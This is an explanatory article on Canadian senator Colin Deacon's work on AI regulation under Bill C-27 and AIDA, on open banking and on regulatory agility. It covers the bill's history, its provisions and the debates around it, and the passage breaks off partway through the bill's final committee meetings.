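# Senator Colin Deacon on AI regulation and innovation in Canada

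## Colin Deacon's career and the AI bill of 2022

Colin Deacon is a Canadian senator from Nova Scotia who ran technology companies before he entered Parliament. Since 2018 he has worked there on privacy law, digital government and the rules for new technologies. He was also to guide Bill C-27 through the Senate, which contained the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), Canada's first proposed law on AI in the private sector. The government tabled the bill in June 2022, and it died in January 2025 while still before a House of Commons committee.

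### From start-ups to the Senate

Deacon, born in 1959, was chief executive of SpellRead, a company that trained teachers in Canada and the United States in a method of reading instruction, until 2006. In 2009 he founded BlueLight Analytics, a Halifax firm whose technology helps dental fillings last longer. The firm sold its products in dozens of countries and worked with most of the large dental manufacturers, according to *Sen. Colin Deacon*, a profile by Kids Brain Health Network, a research network on whose board he has served.

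Prime Minister Justin Trudeau named Colin Deacon to the Senate on 15 June 2018. The Canadian Press reported in *Nova Scotia entrepreneur becomes latest appointee to Senate* (2018) that Deacon had given thousands of dollars to the Liberal Party since 2007, though his latest donations had gone to Michael Chong, a candidate for the Conservative leadership. Deacon had applied for the seat. About three years into the job, he explained in the Senate of Canada's interview *Meet Senator Colin Deacon* that he wanted the new arm's-length selection process to take entrepreneurs seriously as a group that the Senate should represent.

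In the same interview, Deacon said his biggest concern was the culture in Ottawa, where a single mistake can end the career of a politician or public servant, so hardly anyone tries anything new. As a counterexample, he cited the pandemic, when officials took less than three weeks to build the systems that paid emergency benefits to millions of people. Of his committee work, he was proudest of a study of open banking, which lets customers share their bank data with other firms. The Office of Senator Colin Deacon's later *Biography* lists "greater regulatory agility, particularly in response to emerging technologies" among his priorities.

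### What a senator can do to a government bill

The governor general appoints Canada's senators on the prime minister's advice, and they may serve until age 75. A bill that starts in the House of Commons goes to the Senate only after the Commons has passed it. Senators then debate it, hear witnesses in committee and vote, and they can pass, amend or defeat it. If they amend it, it returns to the Commons. If the Commons rejects the change, the Senate has to decide whether to insist on it, as the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) explained during a recent dispute.

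That dispute, over Bill C-4, shows the limits of the power in practice. The Commons passed C-4 on 11 December 2025 and the Senate gave it first reading the same day, according to the Standing Senate Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs (2026). Most of the bill dealt with taxes, but its last part set weak privacy rules for political parties. In February 2026 senators voted to make those rules expire after three years. Geist (2026), in *Nobody Wants This*, described this amendment as a deadline for the government to produce something better. Deacon had spoken in favour of it. The Commons rejected it, according to AllMind AI's *Senate's amendment for Bill C-4 rejected, government vows to protect Canadians' privacy*.

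Deacon accepts that the Senate should usually defer to the House of Commons. In his speech on the amendment, *Making Life More Affordable for Canadians Bill* (2026), he endorsed a test from a former colleague, André Pratte. Pratte thought senators should keep opposing the Commons only in rare cases, when the issue bears on the Senate's constitutional role, the public supports or could support them, and the government might realistically change its mind. On most bills, a senator's influence therefore depends on persuading the government to accept a change.

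An independent senator belongs to no party caucus and takes no voting instructions from one. Most independents still join a group, which gives them a share of committee seats. Deacon sat with the Independent Senators Group until July 2023, then moved to the Canadian Senators Group, which senators from several camps had founded in 2019. The byline of *We're at the wrong end of a data vacuum*, an October 2023 article on C-27 that he wrote with Robert Fay, lists him as a member of the Canadian Senators Group. Deacon says that Trudeau asked him in the appointment call to "challenge the government", and that he has taken the request very seriously.

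### The three parts of Bill C-27

François-Philippe Champagne, then minister of innovation, science and industry, introduced Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, on 16 June 2022. The bill would have created three laws. *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), written for the Library of Parliament, describes them.

Part 1 was the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA). It would have replaced the privacy rules in the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), the federal law adopted in 2000 that governs how businesses collect, use and disclose personal information in commercial activity. In British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec, similar provincial laws apply to most businesses instead. PIPEDA rests largely on consent, and its maximum fine was $100,000 when the government tabled C-27. The CPPA would have kept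 consent as the default but added exceptions for some business activities. It would also have given people the right to have their data erased and to get an explanation of certain automated decisions, and raised the maximum fine to $25 million or 5% of a company's global revenue, whichever was higher.

Part 2 would have set up a tribunal of three to six members to hear appeals from the Privacy Commissioner's decisions and impose the financial penalties the commissioner recommended.

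These two parts largely repeated Bill C-11, which the government had introduced in November 2020 and which died when Parliament dissolved for the 2021 election. AIDA, in Part 3, was new. In *Regulating AI in Canada*, the law professor Teresa Scassa (2023) wrote that it surprised many people following the issue because the government had held no public consultation on it. Six months earlier, the prime minister's published instructions to the minister had mentioned AI only in connection with standards, research and support for innovation.

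### How AIDA would have worked

AIDA covered private companies that designed, developed, sold or ran AI systems in trade between provinces or with other countries. It excluded federal government institutions and products under the direction of the defence minister or the two main intelligence agencies. Its broad definition of an AI system, as quoted by the law firm Alexander Holburn, covered any technology that processes data about human activities, at least partly on its own, by machine learning "or another technique", to produce content, decisions, recommendations or predictions.

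Most of the duties applied only to a "high-impact system". Every company responsible for an AI system had to assess whether that system was high-impact (section 7). If it was, the company had to take measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm or biased output (section 8), and monitor whether those measures were followed and worked (section 9). It had to keep general records of the measures and of the reasons for its assessment (section 10). It also had to publish a plain-language description of the system, covering its use, its outputs and the steps taken against risk (section 11), and to tell the minister as soon as feasible if the system caused or was likely to cause "material harm" (section 12). Section 6 set a separate duty on how companies anonymized data and managed it afterwards.

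The bill put the minister in charge of enforcement. The minister could demand a company's records and, on reasonable grounds to believe the company had broken the rules, order an audit at its expense. The minister could then order the company to act on the audit's findings. If a high-impact system posed "a serious risk of imminent harm", the minister could order the company to stop using or supplying it. Any of these orders would have the force of a court order once filed in the Federal Court.

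The minister could delegate nearly all this work to an Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner, but the commissioner could not make regulations. The bill described the commissioner as a senior official of the minister's department. Scassa pointed out that such a commissioner would have had neither independence nor security of tenure, and would have worked inside the department responsible for growing the AI industry.

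The bill set large, specific criminal fines. Canadian prosecutors can pursue such offences by indictment, the more serious procedure, or by summary conviction, the simpler one.

| Offence | Company, maximum fine | Individual, maximum punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the duties in sections 6 to 12, or obstructing or misleading the minister or an auditor | Indictment: $10 million or 3% of global revenue. Summary: $5 million or 2% | Indictment: a fine set by the court. Summary: $50,000 |
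| Using personal data known or believed to be illegally obtained to build or run AI; knowingly or recklessly supplying a system that causes serious harm; supplying one to defraud the public, with substantial economic loss | Indictment: $25 million or 5% of global revenue. Summary: $20 million or 4% | Indictment: a fine set by the court, prison for five years less a day, or both. Summary: $100,000, prison for two years less a day, or both |

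For companies, the higher of the two figures applied. A company charged with breaking its duties could defend itself by showing that it had taken due care to prevent the offence.

### One hiring tool, with the rules half written

Suppose that in 2022 a Halifax company sold software that ranked job applicants for employers across Canada. Deacon described this kind of case in a Senate speech on 5 February 2026, warning that biased algorithms can prejudge people for jobs or loans based on profiles full of false information.

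The company could have settled some questions by reading the bill. Its software was an AI system because it made recommendations from data about people, and it fell within the act because it was sold in several provinces. The bill defined "biased output" as a result that treated someone worse, directly or indirectly and without justification, on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as sex or race. That would have included the results of a tool that marked down women's applications for no good reason, but not those of a tool designed to reduce a disadvantage that such a group already faced.

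The next question was whether the tool was high-impact. Section 36 left the criteria to the Governor in Council, in practice the federal cabinet, which had not written them. The company therefore could not know whether AIDA required it to test for bias or publish anything about its product.

Even a company that assumed the worst would have had trouble preparing. It knew it would need measures against bias, but the bill also left the rules for those measures to cabinet. It could draft its public description, but the minister still had to decide when and how to publish it and what else to include. A rejected applicant might well suffer economic loss, which the bill counted as harm, but another future regulation would determine whether that loss was "material" and so had to be reported to the minister.

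AIDA specified the criminal fines, but it also provided for administrative penalties, which a regulator can impose without a criminal trial. Cabinet was to decide later which breaches would attract these penalties, how large they would be and how a company could appeal. Cabinet would also choose when the act took effect, so a vote in Parliament would not by itself have put any of these duties into force.

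The government presented this as deliberate. The preamble to C-27 called for "an agile regulatory framework", and the Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* described AIDA as the first step towards a new regulatory system. The argument has some merit because cabinet can change a regulation faster than Parliament can change a statute. The bill also came out five months before ChatGPT. By 28 November 2023, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) had sent the Commons committee a letter with amendments on general-purpose systems as well as high-impact ones.

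Scassa thought the government had misunderstood the word "agile". She argued that agile regulation needs a regulator that can experiment, measure results and adjust. One way to do this is a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a firm tests a product while the regulator learns from it. AIDA created no such regulator. It moved rule-making from Parliament to cabinet and the minister, and Scassa warned that the rules might never be written. She cited Canada's anti-spam law, part of which still lacked regulations twelve years after Parliament passed it. She recommended scrapping AIDA and starting again with a proper consultation.

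Her criticism holds, at least for the hiring tool. A government can reasonably leave the details of a bias test until the technology is clearer, but it is much harder to justify asking Parliament to approve fines of up to 3% of global revenue without telling companies which products the main duties cover.

### The sponsor of a bill that never arrived

The Hill Times' *Canada remains at the 'wrong end of the data vacuum'*, published in September 2025, states that Deacon "sponsored both" C-27 and C-11 in the Senate. Taken literally, that is wrong, because neither bill reached the Senate. The Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session*, the official record of the bill's progress, shows that C-27 passed second reading in the Commons on 24 April 2023 and went to committee, and it marks every Senate stage "Not reached". C-11 also died in the Commons.

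Deacon described his role more carefully in February 2026, when he told the Senate that he "had been asked to sponsor" the last two privacy bills and that neither had reached the chamber. A Senate sponsor opens the debate on a bill, explains it to colleagues and answers their questions as it moves through the chamber. An independent can do this for a government bill without joining the government. Deacon had agreed to be a sponsor, but he never gave a sponsor's speech on AIDA and had no chance to move an amendment to it or vote on it.

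Deacon did some groundwork on both bills. In 2021, while C-11 was before the Commons, he held an online session for fellow senators and invited the head of Canada's competition authority to speak first. He wanted them to see how companies with much larger databases can use them to disrupt markets. He followed the Commons proceedings on C-27 closely and wrote the October 2023 article with Fay. He told The Hill Times that AIDA, the bill's AI section, was "the most challenging part" and that he did not know whether it would have made it through.

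## Open banking and control over personal data, 2018 to 2026

Deacon was working on control over personal data well before the government proposed a law on AI. He thinks customers should control the data they generate and be able to send it from one company to another, a right called data portability. He believes this protects people by letting them share data safely, and makes markets more competitive because a new firm can serve a customer without having years of its own records. He has made the case mainly through open banking, which the Senate's banking committee took up about three months after he became a senator. Parliament passed a first law on open banking in 2024, but the system was still not running in early December 2026.

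### How open banking works

Many Canadians use apps that read their bank accounts, for example to track spending or apply for a loan. These apps usually rely on screen scraping, in which the customer gives the app the password for the bank's website, and the app logs in as the customer and copies the data. In his June 2024 speech on the budget bill (Senate of Canada, *Budget Implementation Bill, 2024, No. 1*, 2024), Deacon said that more than 9 million Canadians were using financial apps without a secure, regulated way to share data, and that no liability framework protected them.

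Open banking replaces the password with a direct connection between the bank and the app's owner. To receive data, a firm must first be accredited by meeting rules on matters such as security and financial capacity, and it can lose its accreditation if it breaks them. The customer then chooses what to share and confirms the request with the bank, so the firm never sees the password. The bank sends the data through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software request information from another's in a set format. All participants use the same technical standard, so a new firm does not have to build a different connection for every bank.

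Under the plan the government published with the 2024 budget, liability would move with the data and rest with the party at fault. A bank would be responsible if it sent the wrong person's records, while a budgeting app would be responsible if it leaked records it had received properly. The government is appointing the Ombudsman for Banking Services and Investments, which already handles complaints about banks, to handle open banking complaints, according to Nichols (2026), in *Canada to appoint US-based Financial Data Exchange to set technical standards*.

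Canada plans to start with "read" access, which lets a firm see a customer's data. It plans to add "write" access later, which would also let the firm act on the customer's behalf, for example by making a payment.

### A newcomer applies for a loan

At a Globe and Mail event on 18 October 2022, Deacon named newcomers to Canada as one group that open banking could help, according to his *News* page.

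Suppose a nurse moved from Manila to Halifax two years ago and now wants a car loan. She has paid $1,600 in rent every month from a Canadian bank account but has never had a Canadian credit card or loan. Credit bureaus compile borrowing records for lenders, so they know little about her, and a lender that relies on their scores may turn her down or charge her more.

With open banking, she could ask her bank to send an accredited lender two years of transactions, showing her salary, her regular bills and 24 rent payments. She could share the same records with three other lenders and compare their offers without filling in a form for each. In his 2024 speech, Deacon listed credit for reliable rent payments and quick quotes from several firms as benefits of open banking. At a hearing on 29 May 2024, Bradley Callaghan of the Competition Bureau, the federal agency that enforces competition law,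 also said rent tracking could help people without credit cards, according to the transcript in the Standing Senate Committee on Banking, Commerce and the Economy's *Evidence* (2024).

The nurse would still depend on the lender's judgement, because open banking does not oblige anyone to lend. It would do much less for someone who arrived last month and has almost no Canadian records to share, since Canadian law cannot make a bank in Manila share its records. Senator Toni Varone raised another problem at the hearing. Each lender a customer approaches usually checks with a credit bureau, and repeated checks can lower the customer's score. Varone wanted the framework to include the bureaus, and Callaghan said he was not an expert on how that would work. Unless lenders can give a first quote from the bank data alone, a newcomer who shops around could damage the credit record she is trying to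 build.

### Why control over data might increase competition

Callaghan told the committee that Canadian banking is concentrated, that new firms struggle to enter and that customers rarely switch. A bank has less reason to improve its offer if its customers are unlikely to leave. It also holds the records a rival would need to assess those customers. Data portability makes leaving easier and gives the rival those records. Callaghan argued that even customers who stay can benefit, because their bank knows they could leave.

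In an interview summarized in Tech Newsday's *A conversation with Senator Colin Deacon* (2024), Deacon said that oligopolies hold back innovation and productivity across the Canadian economy. He also wanted the value generated from Canadians' data to stay in the country. Data portability does not guarantee this, because customers may prefer to send their data to a foreign company.

Some of his colleagues had doubts. Senator Tony Loffreda, who had spent 35 years in banking, thought the sector already had plenty of competition, especially from credit unions. Senator Paul Massicotte asked whether open banking had increased competition everywhere it had been tried. Callaghan said he was confident it would bring more competition, but he based this mostly on general principle. He later mentioned that Britain had about 6 million active users at the start of 2023. That is evidence that people will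 use open banking, but not that it has made banks cheaper or better. The argument that open banking would protect consumers is stronger, because millions of Canadians already share their data less safely.

The same reasoning applies to devices. Manufacturers often put digital locks on the software in their products, and copyright law restricted customers' ability to break them. Bill C-244 created an exception for diagnosing, maintaining and repairing a product, and Bill C-294 created one for making it work with other products. Deacon sponsored C-244 in the Senate and spoke on it in February and October 2024. He was also the "friendly critic" of C-294, according to his *Interventions in the Senate Chamber*; a critic gives the main reply to a bill's sponsor. Both bills became law in November 2024. They give customers less than open banking would, because they let owners bypass the lock but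 do not require the manufacturer to help.

### From a Senate study to a law

On 27 September 2018, the Senate authorized its banking committee to study open banking, and the committee tabled its final report on 19 June 2019 (Standing Senate Committee on Banking, Trade and Commerce, *Open Banking*, 2019). The report found that "control over personal financial data should lie with the consumer" (Goulard, Reynolds and colleagues, *Canada must take action on open banking*, 2019). It estimated that about 4 million Canadians were using screen-scraping apps, less than half the number of users Deacon gave five years later. Loffreda has called Deacon "a prime player" in that work.

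The committee wanted quick action. Its first recommendation was to have the Financial Consumer Agency of Canada (FCAC) oversee screen scraping and handle complaints until the government chose a permanent regulator. The government kept consulting instead. In 2021 the Liberal Party promised to have open banking in place by January 2023, but it missed that date.

On 9 October 2023, the Globe and Mail published an article in which Deacon discussed the government's aversion to risk. Open banking was then speeding up in the United States but had stalled in Canada, according to the 2023 entries on Senator Colin Deacon's *News* page. A week later, The Hill Times published the "data vacuum" article on Bill C-27, in which Deacon and Fay argued that policy should centre on consumer trust and control, and that Canada increasingly limits its potential if it only follows other countries.

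The first open banking legislation was the Consumer-Driven Banking Act, which used Ottawa's new name for open banking. It was part of Bill C-69, which implemented parts of the 2024 budget. Deacon spoke on the bill on 20 June 2024, the day it became law. He welcomed the act as the first legislative action after seven years and three consultations, during which Canada had gone from a leader to a "global laggard". But he disliked that the House of Commons had sent the Senate two omnibus bills, totalling 1,209 pages, just before the summer break, and he wondered aloud whether he was adding to the problem by supporting them.

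He also worried that the FCAC, which the law made the permanent regulator, lacked the skills and culture for the job. The Standing Senate Committee on Banking, Commerce and the Economy's *Thirteenth Report* (2024) expressed "serious reservations" about the same choice, partly because the agency's enforcement powers were fairly new. The committee also feared confusion for customers of provincially regulated institutions such as credit unions. It asked the government to consider removing the section from the bill for more consultation, but also stressed the need to move quickly.

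Deacon also worried that a financial regulator would build a system only for financial data. He wanted banking to be the first step towards people's control over their health, energy and other records, as in Australia and Britain. He was counting on the privacy part of Bill C-27 for this, because it would have created broader "data mobility rights". When C-27 died, Canada was left with a law for bank data but no general right to data mobility.

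### The banks' concerns and Deacon's replies

The Canadian Bankers Association, which represents more than 60 banks, told the Senate committee in May 2024 that it supported open banking. Alana Barnes, its director of digital policy, said the next round of legislation still had to deal with privacy, security, liability and accreditation. The association wanted common rules for every participant. It also wanted any firm that received data to be required to share data back when a customer asked, so that banks would not be the only ones sharing it.

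Deacon replied that whenever he asked the association about open banking, it said it was fully supportive, "but" consumers and privacy needed protection and someone had to manage liability. Everybody wanted those things, he said: "Those aren't 'buts.'" The government's consultations had been dealing with them for years. Earlier that day, Callaghan had told the committee that in the bureau's case against the Toronto Real Estate Board, privacy turned out to be a pretext for keeping out an innovative competitor.

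Deacon also rejected the idea that open banking creates a prudential risk, the danger that a financial firm will fail and be unable to pay what it owes, saying that the system only shares data. He is largely right about read access, and Andrew Ross, the association's senior vice-president for payments, agreed that the same concerns about capital do not arise when no money moves. But Deacon's argument does not cover write access, which he also wants and which would let firms start payments. A firm with write access could send a customer's money to the wrong place and be unable to repay it, and Ross said later phases would have to address this.

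They disagreed most sharply over who should control the technical standard. The bankers wanted the government to choose the Financial Data Exchange (FDX), a non-profit founded in the United States. Ross said more than 230 organizations were already involved with its standard, which would make it quicker to adopt and could help Canadian firms sell in the American market. Deacon objected that FDX reported to an American board dominated by American banks. Anthony Durocher of the Competition Bureau had warned that a well-meant system can suffer "death by a thousand cuts" if the people who run it have an interest in the outcome. For example, they could limit how often an app may update its data in a way that suits the banks better than their competitors. Deacon suggested that if Canada used FDX, it should require a Canadian division run by people at arm's length from the process.

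He was less convincing when he warned that Canadian data passing through an American system would be subject to the PATRIOT Act, a US surveillance law. As Nichols explained, FDX writes the standard but does not move or store customers' data. American law could still apply to data that a bank or app chose to keep on American servers, regardless of who wrote the standard.

### Where the system stands in December 2026

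Deacon kept asking about progress after the 2024 act. On 25 June 2025 he reminded the government that it had promised to launch the framework by early 2026, and pointed out that money promised to the FCAC was missing from the spending estimates. Marc Gold, the government's representative in the Senate, had no timeline to give him, according to the Senate of Canada's *Open Banking* (2025). The November 2025 budget proposed making the Bank of Canada the regulator instead of the FCAC. Senator Diane Bellemare had asked at the May 2024 hearing why the government had not given the Bank that role.

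The government published draft regulations in June 2026. McLauchlan (2026) reported in *Feds release proposed open banking regulations* that they would require banks to share account and transaction data on request, but came without a clear launch date. Taylor, Flynn and Grant (2026), in *Canada Advances Consumer-Driven Banking Framework with Proposed Regulations*, called them the first detailed look at what firms would have to do to take part.

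Choosing a standards body then took months longer than planned, because officials had come to share Deacon's concern about FDX. With the United States waging a trade war and threatening to annex Canada, the Department of Finance repeatedly postponed the appointment, according to *Ottawa chooses the U.S.-based Financial Data Exchange* (Brownell, 2026). The department chose FDX on 20 November 2026, after FDX set up a Canada Council to make decisions independently of the parent organization. Only Canadian residents and businesses can vote on the council, and Canada can use and amend the standard permanently.

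This is close to the Canadian division that Deacon had suggested two and a half years earlier, although there is no sign that his suggestion led to it. It meets his demand for Canadian control better than his demand for independence. The council's members come from FDX's membership, and its co-chairs work for the bank CIBC and the financial technology firm Wealthsimple, so companies with a stake in the rules will still help write them. The delay also shows that his two aims can conflict. Supporters of open banking had warned that choosing another body or creating a new one could add years to the wait.

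Deacon has come closer to getting a data-sharing system that goes beyond banking. *Ottawa extends open banking principles to other sectors* (Brownell, 2026) reported that, in the November 2026 budget, the government said it wanted companies in telecommunications, transportation and other sectors to share data with third parties at a customer's request. Open banking itself had not yet launched, and write access was further off. For now, a borrower would still have to give a lender a banking password or bank statements.

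## The case that Parliament regulates too slowly, 2023 to January 2025

In May 2023, Deacon and Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative MP from Calgary, launched the Parliamentary Caucus on Emerging Technology. The government had tabled Bill C-27, which included AIDA, eleven months earlier, and no committee had yet studied it. Both thought Parliament was far too slow for technologies like AI, but they disagreed about what to do with AIDA.

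### A caucus without formal powers

Hemmadi (2023) reports in *Rempel Garner, Deacon form multi-partisan ‘emerging tech caucus’* that Rempel Garner suggested the group while she and Deacon were talking about ChatGPT. They hoped to meet every week or two with companies, academics and civil society groups, so that MPs and senators could learn about new technologies outside party debates. Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party (NDP) and Liberal Anthony Housefather soon joined them as co-chairs.

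The caucus could not summon witnesses or amend bills, as a parliamentary committee can. Deacon hoped members would agree on some ideas and propose them to other parliamentarians. He counted at least eight senators at the launch, though he and Rempel Garner would not name the members.

The caucus reported on its summer discussions that autumn. Goldberg, in *Emerging technology policy*, listed its five findings:

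1. Parliament needs more cross-party forums for discussing and learning about issues like AI.
2. Canada can benefit from working with other countries on them.
3. Standards and other tools could help until legislation is in force.
4. The government should look for ways to regulate AI with more agility.
5. Canada should consider how other countries' approaches could work at home.

All five are about how to make rules rather than what an AI company should have to do, so they were little help to MPs deciding the details of AIDA.

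### Deacon's timeline for AIDA

"Pace is the biggest issue," Deacon said in BetaKit's *Caucus group launched to deal with emerging technology like AI, blockchain*. His example was C-27. He thought the bill was "probably a year away" from passing, and that officials would then need two or three years to write the regulations needed to make it work.

| Event | Date | Months after tabling |
|---|---|---|
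| Government tables C-27 | June 2022 | 0 |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | End of November 2022 | 5 |
| Deacon makes his estimate | May 2023 | 11 |
| Parliament passes the bill (estimate) | About May 2024 | 23 |
| Regulations are ready (estimate) | May 2026 to May 2027 | 47 to 59 |

By this estimate, companies would have waited four to five years for the full rules, and the best-known AI product in the world appeared in the first five months of that wait. Deacon told colleagues on 22 June 2023, "We regulate in decades, and these technologies are changing each month" (Senate of Canada, *Parliamentary Caucus on Emerging Technology*, 2023).

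His estimate was optimistic, since the bill never passed. Despite the delay, AIDA would have covered ChatGPT, because its definition of an AI system included software that generates content. The bill's weakness was that it had no duties designed for a system people can use for almost anything.

Rempel Garner wanted to drop the bill. In April 2023 she gave a speech in the House of Commons, which she also published as the article *AI is changing at warp speed. Government is crawling along behind*. She compared AIDA to a bill regulating scribes four months after the invention of the printing press. She objected that a few regulators would make the important decisions in private and that the final regulations were years away. She wanted Parliament to educate itself, agree on principles in public and direct the government to follow them.

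Yoshua Bengio, the scientific director of the Quebec AI institute Mila, gave the Commons industry committee the opposite advice on 5 February 2024. "An imperfect law with regulations to be adopted later is better than no law," he said, according to Tech Newsday's *Pass Canadian AI law as soon as possible, expert tells Parliament* (2024). He shared Deacon's concern about the wait for regulations, so he proposed that some duties take effect as soon as the bill became law. Companies would have to register AI systems above a set capacity and disclose information about their safety and security. He also wanted developers to show that a system was safe before they finished training it.

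Bengio's plan dealt with the delay more directly than Rempel Garner's, because starting again would have added at least another year or two. A capacity threshold can also go out of date, but a government can change one number more easily than write a full set of rules.

### Why Deacon rejected a pause

Slowing the technology down was another way to give lawmakers time. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Bengio signed the letter.

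Deacon told BetaKit that he did not think a pause was reasonable, because "bad actors will continue to move ahead" and only "the good guys" might stop. He thought parliamentarians had to find a way to keep up. Rempel Garner was more open to a pause. In February 2023 she and the AI researcher Gary Marcus had suggested that governments could pause the deployment of new AI while they set up a system similar to clinical trials for drugs.

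Deacon's objection works well against a voluntary pause, but the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked for more than that. It called for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. The letter did not explain how anyone would check that a lab had stopped. The institute's later *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested applying the pause to training runs above a certain amount of computation, and pointed to the letter's call for governments to track large pools of computing power.

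The institute also argued that other countries would not catch up, because very few developers could train such models and six months was too short for anyone else to close the gap. But it admitted in the same document that the safety measures it wanted would take longer than six months to arrange. If governments extended the pause until those measures were ready, Deacon's objection would become much stronger. Canada had no power to stop training in the United States or China, so any Canadian moratorium would have depended on an international agreement.

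### What an outdated rule cost electric-car drivers

Deacon's most detailed example of slow regulation is electric car charging. In *Stagnant regulations impair innovation and economic growth*, a February 2023 article, he complained that until November 2022 charging stations could bill for time but not for the electricity they delivered. Reevely (2022) explained in *How 38-year-old rules on electricity sales hold back Canada’s next generation* that the restriction came from a 1985 law written for meters in homes and businesses. Stations could also charge a flat fee or give the power away.

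Billing by time is unfair because cars charge at different speeds. Frédérique Bouchard of the charging company Flo told Reevely that a Ford Mach-E might take on as much electricity in 20 minutes as her 2012 Chevrolet Volt would in four hours. At the same price per minute, she would pay 12 times as much. Some networks set different prices for different charger settings, but this only roughly corrected the problem.

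Deacon argued that the rule also discouraged landlords and condo managers from installing chargers, because they could not recover the cost of the power. He returned to the example in November 2025, in the Senate of Canada's *Bill to Amend the Weights and Measures Act* (2025), adding that Ottawa had spent an estimated $4 billion or more since 2016 on subsidies for electric cars and chargers while its own rules held back private investment. Accurate Canadian-made meters sold around the world did not meet the federal specifications.

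Measurement Canada, the agency responsible, announced a temporary exemption at the end of October 2022. Industry representatives told Reevely that the exemption was a useful first step but did not solve the problem for fast chargers, where billing by time caused the most trouble. Low revenue also kept investors away. Bouchard said even a busy mid-speed charger might bring in only $2,000 a year.

The example supports Deacon's view that old rules can be expensive and that a regulator can sometimes fix them without waiting for Parliament. It is a weaker guide to AI. The electricity law stopped businesses from selling a useful service in a sensible way. The main problem with AI was that Canada had no law specific to it, so a company could sell a biased hiring tool without first testing it.

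### Sandboxes and standards

In his June 2023 statement, Deacon asked for a government-wide framework for using regulatory sandboxes and standards. Both ideas had come up during the Senate's work on Bill S-6, which aimed to modernize federal regulations, and he said the Treasury Board was examining them.

The European Union's AI Act already provides for sandboxes. Suppose the Halifax company with the hiring tool joined one in Canada. The regulator might let it try the tool with three employers for six months, as long as a recruiter also read every application. The regulator would then check whether the tool ranked women below men with similar qualifications. If it did, the regulator could end the trial before the tool spread to hundreds of employers. The trial would also help officials decide what kind of bias test to require of other companies.

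A standard could then make that test usable by every company. Software makers, employers, academics and regulators would agree on how many applications to test, which groups to compare and how large a gap in the results counts as a failure. An accredited auditor could certify products that passed.

In his February article, Deacon supported a proposal from Keith Jansa, chief executive of the Digital Governance Council, to give such standards legal force by letting cabinet recognize those that protect people at least as well as the law requires. An expert panel would review each standard before the minister approved it and sent it to cabinet. A company that met the standard would then have met the regulation. The experts could revise their test when the technology changed, without waiting for Parliament to pass another act.

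He set two conditions: the organization that wrote the standard had to follow the best international practices, and the standard could not reduce the public's protection from unsafe products, poor services or hazardous conditions. He warned in the same article that simple deregulation can put the public at risk.

### Whether the tools would protect the public

A sandbox can weaken protection because companies join it partly to escape the normal consequences of breaking the rules. Fortune (2024) praised the European sandboxes for letting businesses innovate "without fear of incurring fines or penalties". That benefits businesses more than a job applicant whom an experimental tool wrongly rejects. At a minimum, the company should have to tell her about the trial, and she should keep her right to a human review and to complain about discrimination. Deacon's short statement did not discuss such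 safeguards.

Scassa's objection to housing AIDA's commissioner in the industry department also applies to a sandbox run by that department. In *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, Brandusescu and Sieber (2025) argue that when a department both promotes and regulates a technology, promotion tends to take priority. Their main example is nuclear power, and they see the government's "agile" approach to digital policy as a form of haste. A sandbox run by an independent regulator would avoid much of this problem.

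The danger with standards is that the largest companies can afford to send the most people to the meetings where experts write them. Sanchez-Graells, in *Procuring AI without understanding it. Way to go?*, made a similar objection to British plans for buying AI for the public sector. If the AI industry develops the standards, it largely sets the benchmark for judging its own products, and an independent auditor can only check them against that benchmark. Makers of hiring software, for example, could choose a test for bias that their products already pass.

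This risk is why Deacon worried about American banks controlling the open banking standard. His first condition would help if it guaranteed seats and funding for consumer groups and outside experts. His second condition is harder to apply to AI. The law already sets how accurate an electricity meter must be, so officials can tell whether a new standard is at least as strict. AIDA set no such level for bias, so the standard itself would have determined how much protection people received. Experts are well placed to decide how to measure a gap between men and women, but Parliament or an accountable regulator should decide how large a gap the law allows.

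Standards may not be quick either, as Ottawa's delay in choosing a standards body for open banking showed.

### How Bill C-27 died

The Commons took ten months, including six days of debate, to send C-27 to the industry committee in April 2023. The committee then took five months to start work.

François-Philippe Champagne, the innovation minister, appeared before the committee on 26 September 2023 and described amendments to his own bill. He planned to provide the exact wording only when clause-by-clause review began, when members vote on each part of a bill. Two days later the committee voted to demand the text. He sent the privacy amendments on 20 October and the AIDA amendments on 28 November, according to the law firm Gowling WLG's *Download Bill C-27 timeline of developments* (Mondaq, 2024). By then the committee had held ten meetings on the bill.

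The AIDA amendments were substantial. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) shows them marked up against the original text. A schedule in the act would have listed the uses that made a system high-impact, so cabinet would no longer have had to define the term from scratch. Employment was one of those uses, which would have settled the Halifax company's main question. Before releasing a general-purpose system, a developer would have had to assess the foreseeable harms, test its safeguards against them and have a third party check its compliance. Many details still depended on future regulations.

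The committee heard 69 witnesses and began clause-by-clause review on 8 April 2024, but progress was very slow. At one meeting that month, the Liberal MP Jennifer O'Connell complained that Conservatives had spent more than 15 minutes on whether to call something "Schedule 1" or just "Schedule", according to openparliament.ca.

The biggest obstacle was the proposed privacy tribunal, which the Conservatives thought would add a useless layer of bureaucracy. They wanted to give its powers to the Privacy Commissioner and let companies appeal straight to the courts, as the Conservative MP Rick Perkins explained in the House of Commons' *Evidence, Number 136* (2024). The government wanted to keep the tribunal. This dispute arose in clause 2 of the bill, and AIDA was in clause 39.

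The committee held only three more meetings on C-27 after the summer of 2024:

- **19 September:** Rempel Garner, who had just joined the committee, moved to study a loan program for young entrepreneurs. Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois replied that the motion would clog the agenda and delay work on C-27, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #134 for Industry, Science and Technology*.
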